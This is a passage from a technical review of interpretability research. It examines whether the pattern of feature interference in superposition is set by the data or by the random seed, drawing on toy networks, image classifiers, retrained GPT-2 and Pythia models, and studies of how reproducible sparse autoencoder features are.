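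Here $v_i$ is the direction in which input *i* moves the compressed vector, and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. In the trained networks, each class's input and readout directions nearly coincided, so each entry of the perturbation is the overlap of one feature with class *b* minus its overlap with class *a*. Finding a perturbation therefore measures a small part of the interference pattern.

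Two checks support this reading. The perturbations found by an automatic search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, compared with about 0 for random directions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, so overlaps were unnecessary, 1,000 attempts produced no successful perturbation.

Rotation has no effect on the measurement because the formula contains only dot products, which stay the same when all of a network's directions rotate together. The best perturbation for one network is therefore also the best for a rotated copy of it, even if none of their neurons match. If perturbations made on one network fail on another, a difference in which neurons represent which features cannot be the reason.

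Two networks that represent the same features can have different best perturbations if the features interfere differently. In an example from Stevinson and colleagues, two networks both represent three classes in two dimensions, with class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1). Class 3 is at (0.71, 0.71) in network A, halfway between the other two, and at (0.71, −0.71) in network B. To move the answer from class 1 to class 2, the best perturbation changes the three inputs in the proportions −1, 1 and 0 in A, but −1, 1 and −1.41 in B. The third input therefore has no effect on this change in A but has the largest effect in B. When A's perturbation is applied to B, it shifts the score of class 2 relative to class 1 by only about 71% as much as B's own best perturbation of the same size.

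Stevinson and colleagues trained ten networks in each of three conditions, giving 45 pairs of networks per condition. In the first, all inputs were independent. In the second, each class had a partner that became active with it. In the third, which they call global correlation, the classes formed a ring, and classes close to each other tended to be active together. For every pair, they calculated the correlation between the two tables of cosines and counted how often a perturbation made on one network worked on the other.

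| Training inputs | Agreement, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 30 classes in 10 | 90 classes in 30 | Perturbations that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Global | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 98% |

The 45 pairs come from only ten networks, so they are not independent, but the gap between 5% and 98% is too wide for that to matter. Global correlations fixed the order of the classes around the ring, and the seed determined little beyond the rotation. Pairing the inputs put partners at right angles but did not constrain the rest of the arrangement.

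The pairing also fixes a smaller share of the overlaps in the table as networks grow. With 6 classes, it fixes 3 of 15 overlaps (20%), and with 90 classes, it fixes 45 of 4,005 (about 1%). This is probably why agreement in the paired condition falls so close to the level for independent inputs. Average agreement can therefore be low even when every seed reproduces a few of the overlaps.

By the symmetry argument, the average agreement for independent inputs should be exactly zero, so the 0.17 is puzzling. Perhaps the ten networks shared a finite set of training examples in which some classes happened to coincide more than others. Whatever the cause, perturbations had almost no ability to transfer.

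Elhage and colleagues (2022) suggested that perturbations might transfer if correlations shape the arrangement of features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied the amount of interference instead of its pattern. They trained toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions and varied how rare the features were. Networks with more superposition were more sensitive to perturbations, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Adding perturbed inputs to the training data reduced superposition, and in the pair of networks they examined in detail, the average overlap was about half as large.

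The size of the overlaps therefore depends on how the network is trained as well as on the features. Gorton and Lewis found the geometry before and after this training "strikingly similar", but they compared the shapes of graphs by eye. All 100 features had the same statistics, so similar shapes do not imply that the same pairs of features overlapped. Gorton and Lewis also examined ResNet18, an image-recognition network. Superposition cannot be measured directly there, so they used the reconstruction error of SAEs as a substitute. The error was lower for versions trained on perturbed images, which fits the toy results.

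### Image classifiers

The ring of classes is an extreme case designed to produce a strong effect, so Stevinson and colleagues repeated the comparison on image classifiers, whose training data contain the correlations that occur in photographs. They used four standard datasets with between 10 and 200 classes. They inserted a narrow layer before the final layer and varied its number of dimensions from a fifth of the number of classes to the full number. The final layer has one direction for each class, so the features and their directions are again known. They trained each version from five seeds.

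The interference patterns agreed closely between seeds, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99 in all sixteen combinations of dataset and width, far above the level for random weights. They agreed even where the overlaps were small. For CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles, the average size of a cosine fell from 0.61 with two dimensions to 0.12 with ten, while the correlation between seeds fell only from 0.99 to 0.80. The overlaps also affected the perturbations of the images. In one case, a perturbation that changed the network's answer from truck to car also raised its score for ship and lowered its score for horse, as expected from the class directions.

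These results show that separate training runs can produce almost the same interference pattern on natural data, but they leave open whether *unrelated* concepts also overlap in the same way each time. The features here are class labels, and "cat" lies close to "dog" because the two look alike. A network gives similar directions to classes it has trouble telling apart, and these are the same classes for every seed.

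A further experiment by Stevinson and colleagues supports this explanation. They adapted an existing classifier, trained on 14 million images from more than 21,000 classes, to CIFAR-10. It made almost no mistakes, so it did not regularly confuse any of the classes. The class directions were now about equally spaced, and their order differed at random between seeds, because the network could separate every class equally well and the classes were interchangeable again. Ten classes spaced evenly around a circle can have 181,440 different interference patterns, all with the same overlap distribution.

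### Interference that helps

So far, interference has been a cost that training reduces or tolerates. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, showed that it can also be useful. Take two features that always appear together with equal strength, so that $f_1 = f_2$, and a network with a single dimension. Let both features have the weight 0.71 (1/√2) in that dimension. The readout of the first feature is then

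$$\tfrac12 f_1 + \tfrac12 f_2 = f_1 .$$

Half of the correct answer comes from the feature itself and half from interference. The two directions have a cosine of 1, the largest possible overlap, and the readout has no error.

The general case starts from a network without the ReLU. Its output is *Pf*, where *f* is the list of feature values and $P = W^\top W$, and the output for feature *i* is

$$\hat f_i = P_{ii} f_i + I_i, \qquad I_i = \sum_{j\neq i} P_{ij} f_j .$$

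It has long been known that the best *P* for such a network with *m* dimensions is the projection onto the data's first *m* principal components, the *m* directions along which the feature values vary most. (The bias takes care of the averages, so *f* here means deviations from the average.) If the data vary only in those directions, the projection leaves every input unchanged, $\hat f_i = f_i$, and the interference is

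$$I_i = (1 - P_{ii})\, f_i .$$

Since $P_{ii}$ lies between 0 and 1, the interference always has the same sign as the feature's true value. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. With real data, the formula becomes $I_i = (1-P_{ii})f_i - \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the feature that the *m* components miss. The ReLU and a negative bias can remove some of the resulting false signals.

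The projection *P* depends only on the data, provided that the last component it keeps varies more than the first one it drops. Every training run that reaches this optimum therefore has the same interference pattern, whatever its random seed. The matrix *W* can still be any rotation of the solution, so the assignment of features to neurons remains arbitrary.

Whether networks with a ReLU learn such solutions depends on their constraints. Filtering out interference requires each feature direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features represented, whereas for the projection they add up to only *m*. Prieto and colleagues argue that a narrow layer, or weight decay (a common penalty on large weights), therefore favours constructive interference.

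Prieto and colleagues tested this on real text with known features. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the" and "of". Each input was a list of zeros and ones showing which of these words occurred in a passage of 20 lines. They trained Elhage's toy network to compress and restore about 1.6 million of these lists. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when they added weight decay.

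The names of the months show how the geometry follows the text. January occurs with February and December more often than with August, and the correlations between the twelve months form a ring. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months lay in order around a circle. No two were at right angles, yet a decoder without a ReLU recovered 98% of the variation in the months. The direction for "Christmas" pointed towards the months it occurs with. On its own, "Christmas" produced a readout of 0.2 instead of the correct 1, and words such as "December" supplied part of the rest. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Christmas", interference from other words improved its readout. When a passage listed all the months, their contributions nearly cancelled, so they did not produce a false readout for "Christmas".

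This account fit most words less well. In a network with 800 dimensions, a decoder without a ReLU could recover only the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU. The argument that the data determine the whole interference pattern applies most directly to those 522 words. Prieto and colleagues have no general theory of when a network uses interference and when it filters it out, but they found the same kinds of clusters and circles in a second collection of text and in a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models.

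The width of the network also affected how the features were arranged. In an artificial version with just twelve months, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the months in a circle. Between six and ten dimensions, the months formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, each month had its own dimension. On the Wikipedia text, the months lost their circular order at a smaller width than the Roman numerals did. Two networks trained on the same text can therefore have different interference patterns simply because one is wider, and the width at which the pattern changes would differ between groups of words.

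### Correlation as the common factor

In some of these experiments, networks put features that occur together at right angles, and in others they put them close together. The difference is mostly due to how many dimensions were available. Elhage and colleagues found right angles where there were enough dimensions and neighbouring directions where there were not, and Prieto and colleagues' network had to represent ten thousand words in far fewer dimensions. Features that often occur together did not, in either case, end up in opposite directions, where they would cancel each other out.

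The disagreement about chance has a similar solution: the seed determines whatever the data leave open. Olah and colleagues used independent features with identical statistics, and the interference weights differed completely between seeds. Stevinson and colleagues found almost the same with independent inputs, but found close agreement between seeds when they changed only the correlations. The data leave nearly everything open in a toy network with independent features, but almost nothing when the classes form a ring.

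Text lies between these extremes, and constructive interference most easily explains shared overlaps between related words, such as "December" and "Christmas". Shared overlaps between unrelated concepts need another explanation, which a third toy experiment by Olah and colleagues partly provides. It used two sets of 100 features, and every input contained two features from one set and none from the other. Overlaps between the sets varied more than overlaps within a set, and some were very large and negative, as expected for features that never occur together.

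The data thus determined that the largest overlaps would be between features from different sets, but not which specific features would overlap, because all the features in a set were alike. Networks trained on such data should agree well on which groups of features overlap, but hardly at all on which individual pairs do. The overlap that Gong and colleagues report between place names and programming-language data types would fit this account, since the two seldom appear in the same passage. But many other pairs of topics also seldom appear together, so that alone does not explain why these two overlap in one model after another.

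## Retraining the same language model from a new random start

The toy experiments can't be repeated exactly in a language model, because nobody knows its features in advance. The closest equivalent is to train the same model several times, keeping the architecture, training text and settings fixed and changing only the random seed. Any difference between the finished models then comes from chance. Agreement is harder to interpret, because it could come from the shared text, architecture or training method. But a new seed is about the smallest change one can make to a model, so a pattern that disappears with a new seed is unlikely to hold across models of different sizes or families.

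### Neurons that recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied replications of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, two language models that OpenAI released in 2019. They used five versions of each model, trained from different random seeds, and ran 100 million tokens of text through every version. For each neuron in one version, they then found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

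With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by chance. To allow for this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search after replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation, averaged over the other four versions, beat this baseline by more than 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, or about 1.3%. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M and higher, at 4.16%, in GPT-2 small. They acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 is a matter of choice.

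Most universal neurons have a clear meaning. Many respond to a single word, and others to a comma in the previous token, a position in the text, medical writing or places in Canada. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Universal neurons are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect from a detector of one rare feature. The activations of the remaining neurons, measured before the layer's activation function, usually follow a rough bell curve. A sum of many independent features would have that distribution too, so many of these neurons are probably mixtures, although the curve alone doesn't prove it.

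The GPT-2 results look much like what Elhage and colleagues said random grouping would produce. Most neurons that recur across seeds have one clear meaning, and hardly any mixture of features recurs as a whole. Which features share a neuron therefore seems to depend largely on the seed.

Even a universal neuron can be partly random. If two neurons each get a share *s* of their variance from a shared feature and the rest from unrelated sources, their correlation is *s*. Each neuron in a pair with a correlation of 0.7 could therefore get 30% of its variance from sources unrelated to the other neuron. Gurnee and colleagues consider something similar for the many near-duplicate neurons they found within single models, which might respond to the same frequent features but to different sets of rare ones. That would fit the mathematical argument that chance matters most among rare features. Their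 rival explanation is that several neurons detect the same feature with independent errors, which makes them more accurate together.

### Universal neurons during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five versions of GPT-2 small through training, using a smaller sample of 5 million tokens. They counted 4.74% of neurons as universal after 100,000 steps, 5.56% after 200,000 and 5.71% after 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. The first checkpoint comes a quarter of the way through training, so these figures don't show when universal neurons first form.

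Nandan and colleagues also removed neurons by setting their outputs to zero. Removing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, most of all in the first layer, while removing non-universal neurons had little effect. The interpretation depends on how many non-universal neurons they removed, which is unclear. The results refer to "all non-universal neurons", which would be about 94% of the total, and it would be remarkable if a model barely needed them. But the description of the method calls them controls, which could mean a smaller sample. In that case universal neurons matter more individually, but the thousands of mixed neurons together could still account for much of the models' performance.

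None of this is direct evidence about interference, because comparing neurons tests only the neuron assignment. Testing the interference pattern requires a quantity that rotation doesn't change.

### Output weights that agree and output weights that don't

An output weight measures how much a feature raises or lowers the score of one possible next token. It is the overlap between what the feature adds to the activations and the direction the model uses to score that token. Models with the same vocabulary can therefore be compared token by token, even if their internal axes are rotated differently.

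In 2023, researchers at Anthropic compared two one-layer transformers trained with identical settings but different seeds. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the 512 neurons of each model and matched features between the two SAEs by how similarly they activated on the same text. The median correlation between a feature and its best match was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons, so features recurred much more consistently across the two models than neurons did.

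The output weights of matching features agreed far less than their activations. Both models had a feature for Arabic script, and the activations of the two features had a correlation of 0.91, but their output weights had a correlation of only 0.23. Both features strongly raised the scores of Arabic tokens. The disagreement came from many small weights on other tokens, which looked like noise. In the most extreme case, two features responded to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their output weights were negatively correlated. The only token on which both features had a large weight was the full stop that follows the abbreviation.

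A model can tolerate such disagreement if other parts of it already make the remaining tokens implausible. When the researchers counted only the weight on the token that came next in the text, features with similar activations also had similar effects. Useful weights agreed between seeds, while interference weights mostly didn't. Olah and colleagues later found the same pattern in their toy network.

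This is some of the most direct evidence that interference in a language model depends on the seed, because it comes from real text and rotation cannot explain it. However, it covers only overlaps between features and tokens, and overlaps between pairs of features might behave differently. The researchers also trained the two SAEs separately, so some of the noise may come from the SAEs rather than the models.

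### A rotation between seeds

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares nine versions of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. It concludes that their residual streams contain the same features in differently rotated spaces, which is hard to reconcile with those noisy weights.

The main test uses an SAE trained on the first version. McCann applied it to the activations of the other versions and measured how well it could reconstruct them. The score is the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. In most layers the SAE did worse than guessing the average. McCann then ran the same text through both models, collected the activations in two matrices, $A_1$ for the first version and $A_N$ for the other, and looked for the rotation that brings them closest together:

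$$R = \arg\min_{O}\ \|A_N O - A_1\|,$$

where *O* can be any rotation or reflection. After this one correction, the same SAE reconstructed the other versions well.

| Nine versions of Pythia-70M | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of an SAE feature's activations in two versions | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
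| SAE features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

The ranges cover seven places in the model, from the input of the first layer to the output of the last.

If the versions differed by an exact rotation, each would have its own assignment of features to neurons but the same interference pattern, because rotation leaves overlaps unchanged. If "place name" overlapped with "number" by 0.3 in one version, it would overlap by 0.3 in all nine, even if the two are unrelated. The useless output weights of the one-layer models would also have agreed.

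The correlations in the table suggest that the rotation is not exact. If it were, each SAE feature would activate identically in both versions after the correction, and the correlation would be 1. McCann calls the remaining difference a small residual, but a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variance. Some of this difference could be harmless, because an SAE feature activates only above a threshold and a slight misalignment can change whether it does. Still, at nearly every place in the model, at least half of the SAE features had correlations of 0.5 or less after the correction.

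Good reconstruction is also weaker evidence than it seems. McCann ran a control on a second model, a small transformer that checks whether brackets match. Its SAE reconstructed random noise with a score of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same mean and covariance as the real activations. An SAE can therefore score well on activations that contain none of its features. A fitted rotation could produce a high score by aligning the directions in which the activations vary most.

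The bracket-matching networks differed by more than a rotation in other respects. McCann searched for the reordering of parts and the rotation that best mapped one network's weights onto another's, but large differences remained. After this alignment, the effects of removing corresponding parts from two networks had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69.

### Is the rotation random?

McCann also claims that the rotation is random, in the sense that every possible rotation is equally likely. That is plausible, since the residual stream has no privileged basis. The evidence is less specific than the claim. One test measures how far *R* is from the identity matrix *I*, which leaves everything in place. The average distance was 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions would give about 32. But for any rotation in *m* dimensions,

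$$\|R - I\|^2 = 2m - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

where tr(*R*) is the sum of the diagonal entries. The distance therefore shows only that this sum is close to zero.

A second test found that the eigenvalues of *R*, which describe the angles through which it turns the space, were distributed like those of a random rotation. A matrix that moves each neuron's value to the next neuron, and the last one's to the first, is clearly not random, but it would have a distance of exactly 32 and almost perfectly evenly spread eigenvalues. McCann checked separately that *R* is not close to any reordering of the neurons, but other structured rotations could also pass these tests. This hardly matters for interference, because any exact rotation preserves the overlaps, random or not.

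In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a shorter account of the same work, McCann asks readers to scrutinise the claim of randomness most closely. McCann also says that the rotation theory would be refuted by a pair of models with at least 10 billion parameters for which the rotation fails to improve reconstruction. Almost any pair should pass that test, since the rotation is chosen to make one model's activations resemble the other's. Measuring how similarly individual features activate after the rotation would be a much harder test.

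A rotation between seeds would also affect steering. McCann made three steering vectors from one version of Pythia-70M, for example by subtracting the average activation on negative sentences from the average on positive ones, and added them unrotated to the other versions. The vectors changed the other versions' output 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but the measure shows only the size of a change, so the vectors may have disrupted the other models. The shorter account lists better transfer after rotation only as a prediction.

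### Directions that match too well

One of McCann's measurements doesn't fit a random rotation. Besides transferring one SAE between versions, McCann trained a separate SAE on each version and compared the directions in their dictionaries without rotating them first. In the middle layers, a direction in one dictionary had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 with its best match in another.

If one model's feature directions were a randomly rotated copy of another's, the dictionaries should hardly match. Each dictionary has 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, so a direction's best match in the other dictionary would have a cosine similarity of about 0.16.

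McCann's explanation is that an SAE's decoder, which contains the dictionary, is aligned between seeds, while its encoder, which computes how strongly each direction is present, depends on the rotated axes. But the decoder's directions are vectors in the same activation space, so if training had fitted them to each model's features, rotating the space would have rotated them too.

A more mundane explanation is that the SAEs all began from the same random dictionary. Suppose training then turned each direction by about 16°, in unrelated ways in different models. Each direction would have a cosine of 0.96 with its starting point, and counterparts in two models would have a cosine of 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92, with each other. The match would then come from the shared starting point and be almost no evidence about the models. Reconstruction could still work, because a dictionary with eight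 times as many directions as dimensions can approximate many vectors even if its directions are nearly arbitrary.

Neither the paper nor the shorter account states how the SAEs were initialised, so this is a guess. It could easily be checked by giving each SAE its own random start, or by comparing the trained dictionaries with their initial values. If the guess is right, the low correlations between activations are also harder to interpret, because an SAE feature that never corresponded to a real feature of the first model would not be expected to behave consistently in the second. The study would still show that the residual streams of different seeds have different axes and that a rotation lines up much of their variation, but it would not show whether the same features overlap.

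### How superposition lowers similarity scores

Retrained models can also be more alike than a low agreement score suggests. Scores based on matching neurons understate similarity when two models spread the same features over their neurons differently, as Longon and colleagues found in toy networks. They then tested two image-recognition networks, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, each trained from two seeds. If differing arrangements were hiding shared features, comparing SAE features instead of neurons should raise the score. It did in both layers they examined in the vision transformer and in a late layer of ResNet50, but it lowered the score in an intermediate layer of ResNet50.

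Longon and colleagues measured the arrangements in the toy networks, but for the image-recognition networks they had to assume that the arrangements differ. They acknowledge that SAEs might raise the score for other reasons, and that real networks might end up with similar arrangements. The second possibility is serious because Stevinson and colleagues found that the class directions of image classifiers agree closely between seeds.

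Rotation has no effect on some other common scores. Representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment compare networks by which inputs produce similar activations in each. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out how superposition affects them. Take two inputs with feature values *f* and *g*. The dot product of their activation vectors is

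$$(Wf)\cdot(Wg) = f^\top W^\top W g = f^\top G\, g,$$

where *G* is the interference pattern. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, both scores approach the cosine between the interference patterns of the two networks, with each table read as one long list of numbers:

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} G^{A}_{ij}\, G^{B}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (G^{A}_{ij})^2\ \sum_{i,j} (G^{B}_{ij})^2}} .$$

Rotated copies of a network score 1. Suppose instead that two networks represent the same *d* features in independent random directions in *m* dimensions. The overlaps between different features are then unrelated across the two networks, so only the diagonal entries, each feature's overlap with itself, contribute reliably to the numerator. The score is about *m*/(*m* + *d*). For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, it is about 0.09, even though both networks represent the same features.

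Such scores can rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. If two networks have 500 dimensions instead of 100, and share only 700 of the 1,000 features each has, the same calculation gives about 0.23. The pair with fewer shared features looks more than twice as similar. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in their simulations.

These low scores follow from the assumption that the directions are independent. Liu and colleagues also tested directions learned in training. They trained pairs of toy networks from different seeds to compress and restore the same 1,024 features. When the compression was strong, a linear formula could only partly predict one network's activations from the other's. Such a formula could undo any rotation, so the networks differed by more than a rotation. But their features were independent and had identical statistics, and the symmetry argument already implies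 that the seed determines which features overlap in that case.

Liu and colleagues compared layers in DINO and CLIP, two kinds of image model, and inferred that real networks arrange their features differently. In most cases, SAE features from one layer predicted the activations of another better than the original neurons did. But they had trained each pair of SAEs jointly, partly to reconstruct each layer's activations from the other's, which is nearly the same task as the test. There were also twice as many SAE features as neurons. Either factor could raise the score even if the two models arranged their features in the same way.

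The formula does suggest a way to test the rotation theory without an SAE. If the nine versions of Pythia-70M were exact rotated copies, any two of them would score 1 on centred kernel alignment, so a clearly lower score would rule that out. A score close to 1 would be harder to interpret, because a few of a language model's features vary much more than the rest and dominate the score. Two versions could score close to 1 even if thousands of rare features overlapped with different features in each.

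## How much randomness comes from sparse autoencoders

Except in a few special cases, nobody can read a language model's feature directions from its weights, so most comparisons of interference use the directions in SAE dictionaries. An overlap between two of these directions may come from the model, from the SAE's random initialization, or from shortcuts that lower the SAE's training loss.

### Training an SAE

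An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a long list *z* of numbers, none of them negative, and the decoder tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary directions, which usually have length 1. In the classic design, training minimises

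$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i ,$$

averaged over many millions of tokens. The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity, so most entries of *z* end up at zero. Many newer SAEs drop the second term and simply keep the *k* largest entries, a design called TopK. The average number of nonzero entries per token is called L0.

Researchers take the dictionary directions as feature directions because the rebuilt vector has the same form as the sum of features in the superposition picture. If a model has a direction for "place name", a dictionary that contains it can rebuild that part of the activation with one entry, while a dictionary that contains only mixtures needs several. It is therefore reasonable to hope that a low loss favours the model's own directions. But the loss depends only on the activations, so a different dictionary that rebuilds them as accurately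 with as few entries can have an equally low loss.

### Same model, different dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the seed for the SAEs' initial weights. They then found the best one-to-one matching between the features of two SAEs, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

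Only 30% of the features were shared for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for one with 32,768 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Even with nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had a clear meaning, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

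Larger dictionaries and larger values of *k* reduced agreement between SAEs, while longer training increased it. SAEs with the classic penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller classic-penalty SAEs on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the many local minima in the loss. They conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

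More information about interference is lost than these percentages suggest, because each overlap involves two features, and both need a counterpart in the other dictionary. If 30% of features have a counterpart, only about 9% of pairs do (0.3²). The overlaps for the remaining pairs can't be compared, even though both dictionaries describe the same model, which has only one interference pattern.

The measured overlaps between the remaining pairs are imprecise. Suppose two features overlap by 0.3 in one dictionary, and each has a cosine of 0.7 with its counterpart in another. If the deviations are unrelated, the counterparts overlap by only about 0.15 on average (0.7² × 0.3), plus some noise. Two models could therefore have exactly the same interference pattern and still look quite different when each is analyzed with a single SAE.

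### Unstable directions in stable regions

The features that fail to reappear are more than noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About half of the features reappeared in almost all of them, and about a tenth in almost none. The average is higher than the 30% figure, probably in part because these SAEs are smaller and the matching rule ignores the encoder.

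The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them barely changed the reconstruction. Their individual directions differed between seeds, but together they spanned roughly the same lower-dimensional subspace of the activation space.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had ordinary directions and another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because an SAE can divide a crowded plane in many equally good ways. This shows the mechanism is possible, but not that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

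Seeds that give different dictionary directions within the same plane can also give different measured overlaps with a stable direction outside it. Suppose the stable direction's projection onto the plane has length 0.5. A dictionary direction in the plane then overlaps with the stable direction by 0.5 times the cosine of its angle to the projection. The overlap is 0.5 for a seed whose dictionary direction lies along the projection, 0.25 for one at 60°, and 0 for one at 90°. The projection has the same length for all three seeds, so comparing overlaps between regions might reveal a pattern that feature-by-feature comparison misses.

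The type of SAE matters as well. These are some of the results for the same layer of GPT-2:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Reappear almost always | Reappear almost never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

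HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. More training helped TopK only up to a point, and about 8% of its features still almost never reappeared after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary. They pooled the features from many runs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained again, with almost no loss in reconstruction. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) penalises the SAE's weights. Other groups have tied the directions to examples from the data, imposed an order on them, or trained on text generated by the model itself. These methods could all make comparisons between models less noisy. But a constraint can also make dictionaries agree for reasons unrelated to the model, so stability alone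 is a poor reason to trust an overlap.

### Meaningful features in a meaningless network

SAEs can also produce structure that training did not put there. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted TopK SAEs to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with the weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size. A language model wrote descriptions of a sample of the SAE features, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens had really activated the feature.

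In many settings, especially in the larger models, the explanations scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. They did little better than chance in a control where each occurrence of a token got a new random vector. The apparent meaning therefore probably comes from the text, because a random network still gives each token a consistent vector. If activations have the form *Dz*, where *z* holds a few active features and *D* holds their directions, multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives (*WD*)*z*. This changes the directions but keeps the features, so an SAE can find them again.

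In the trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random networks mostly responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues criticize the average score of the feature descriptions, and say explicitly that they do not claim SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones.

This result means that interference between two dictionary directions, measured as high cosine similarity, is not by itself evidence of anything the model learned, even if the directions have sensible, unrelated descriptions. Agreement between two models might not be evidence either, because two random networks that process the same text could show some of the same overlaps. An untrained attention layer still mixes the vectors of nearby words, and the text determines which words are near each other.

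### Directions close to their random start

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction during training. On Gemma-2-2B, these restricted SAEs reached an explained variance of 0.79, against 0.85 for normal ones. The descriptions of their features scored 0.88, against 0.90, and edits made with them to the model's factual knowledge worked equally well. When the directions were completely frozen, explained variance fell to between 0.4 and 0.6, but many other scores remained surprisingly good.

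The idea came from a normal JumpReLU SAE. After 5% of its training, most of the improvement in the loss had already happened, but most directions had hardly moved. This was only one SAE early in training, so it doesn't show where the directions end up.

A shared random start may explain why McCann's dictionaries matched so well, but it could also produce a false interference pattern. If every direction kept a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and otherwise changed at random, the overlap tables for two unrelated models of equal width would have a correlation of about 0.41 (0.8⁴), entirely because of the shared start. This could affect comparisons that use Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed.

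When SAEs start from independent initialisations, the same calculation counts in their favour. Two directions that each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with unrelated starting points, and turned as far as they could towards the same target, would reach a cosine of only about 0.5 with each other. But half of the features of Gerasimov and colleagues reappeared almost every time at a cosine of 0.7 or more, so those directions must have moved a long way and ended up in the same places. The stable share collapsed when the same group fitted SAEs to a randomly initialised GPT-2, so where the directions end up must depend on what the model had learned. Reproducibility can therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one, which glosses can't do.

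Reproducible features may still be the wrong ones. In an artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, each activation was a sum of about 20 directions, drawn from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of four SAE types explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them frequent. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. According to the mathematical arguments, chance should matter most for rare features, which are the ones SAEs recover worst. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of the method. *Position* (2025) recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts. An incomplete dictionary can still be valuable for that purpose, but measuring the angle between two features requires a much better one.

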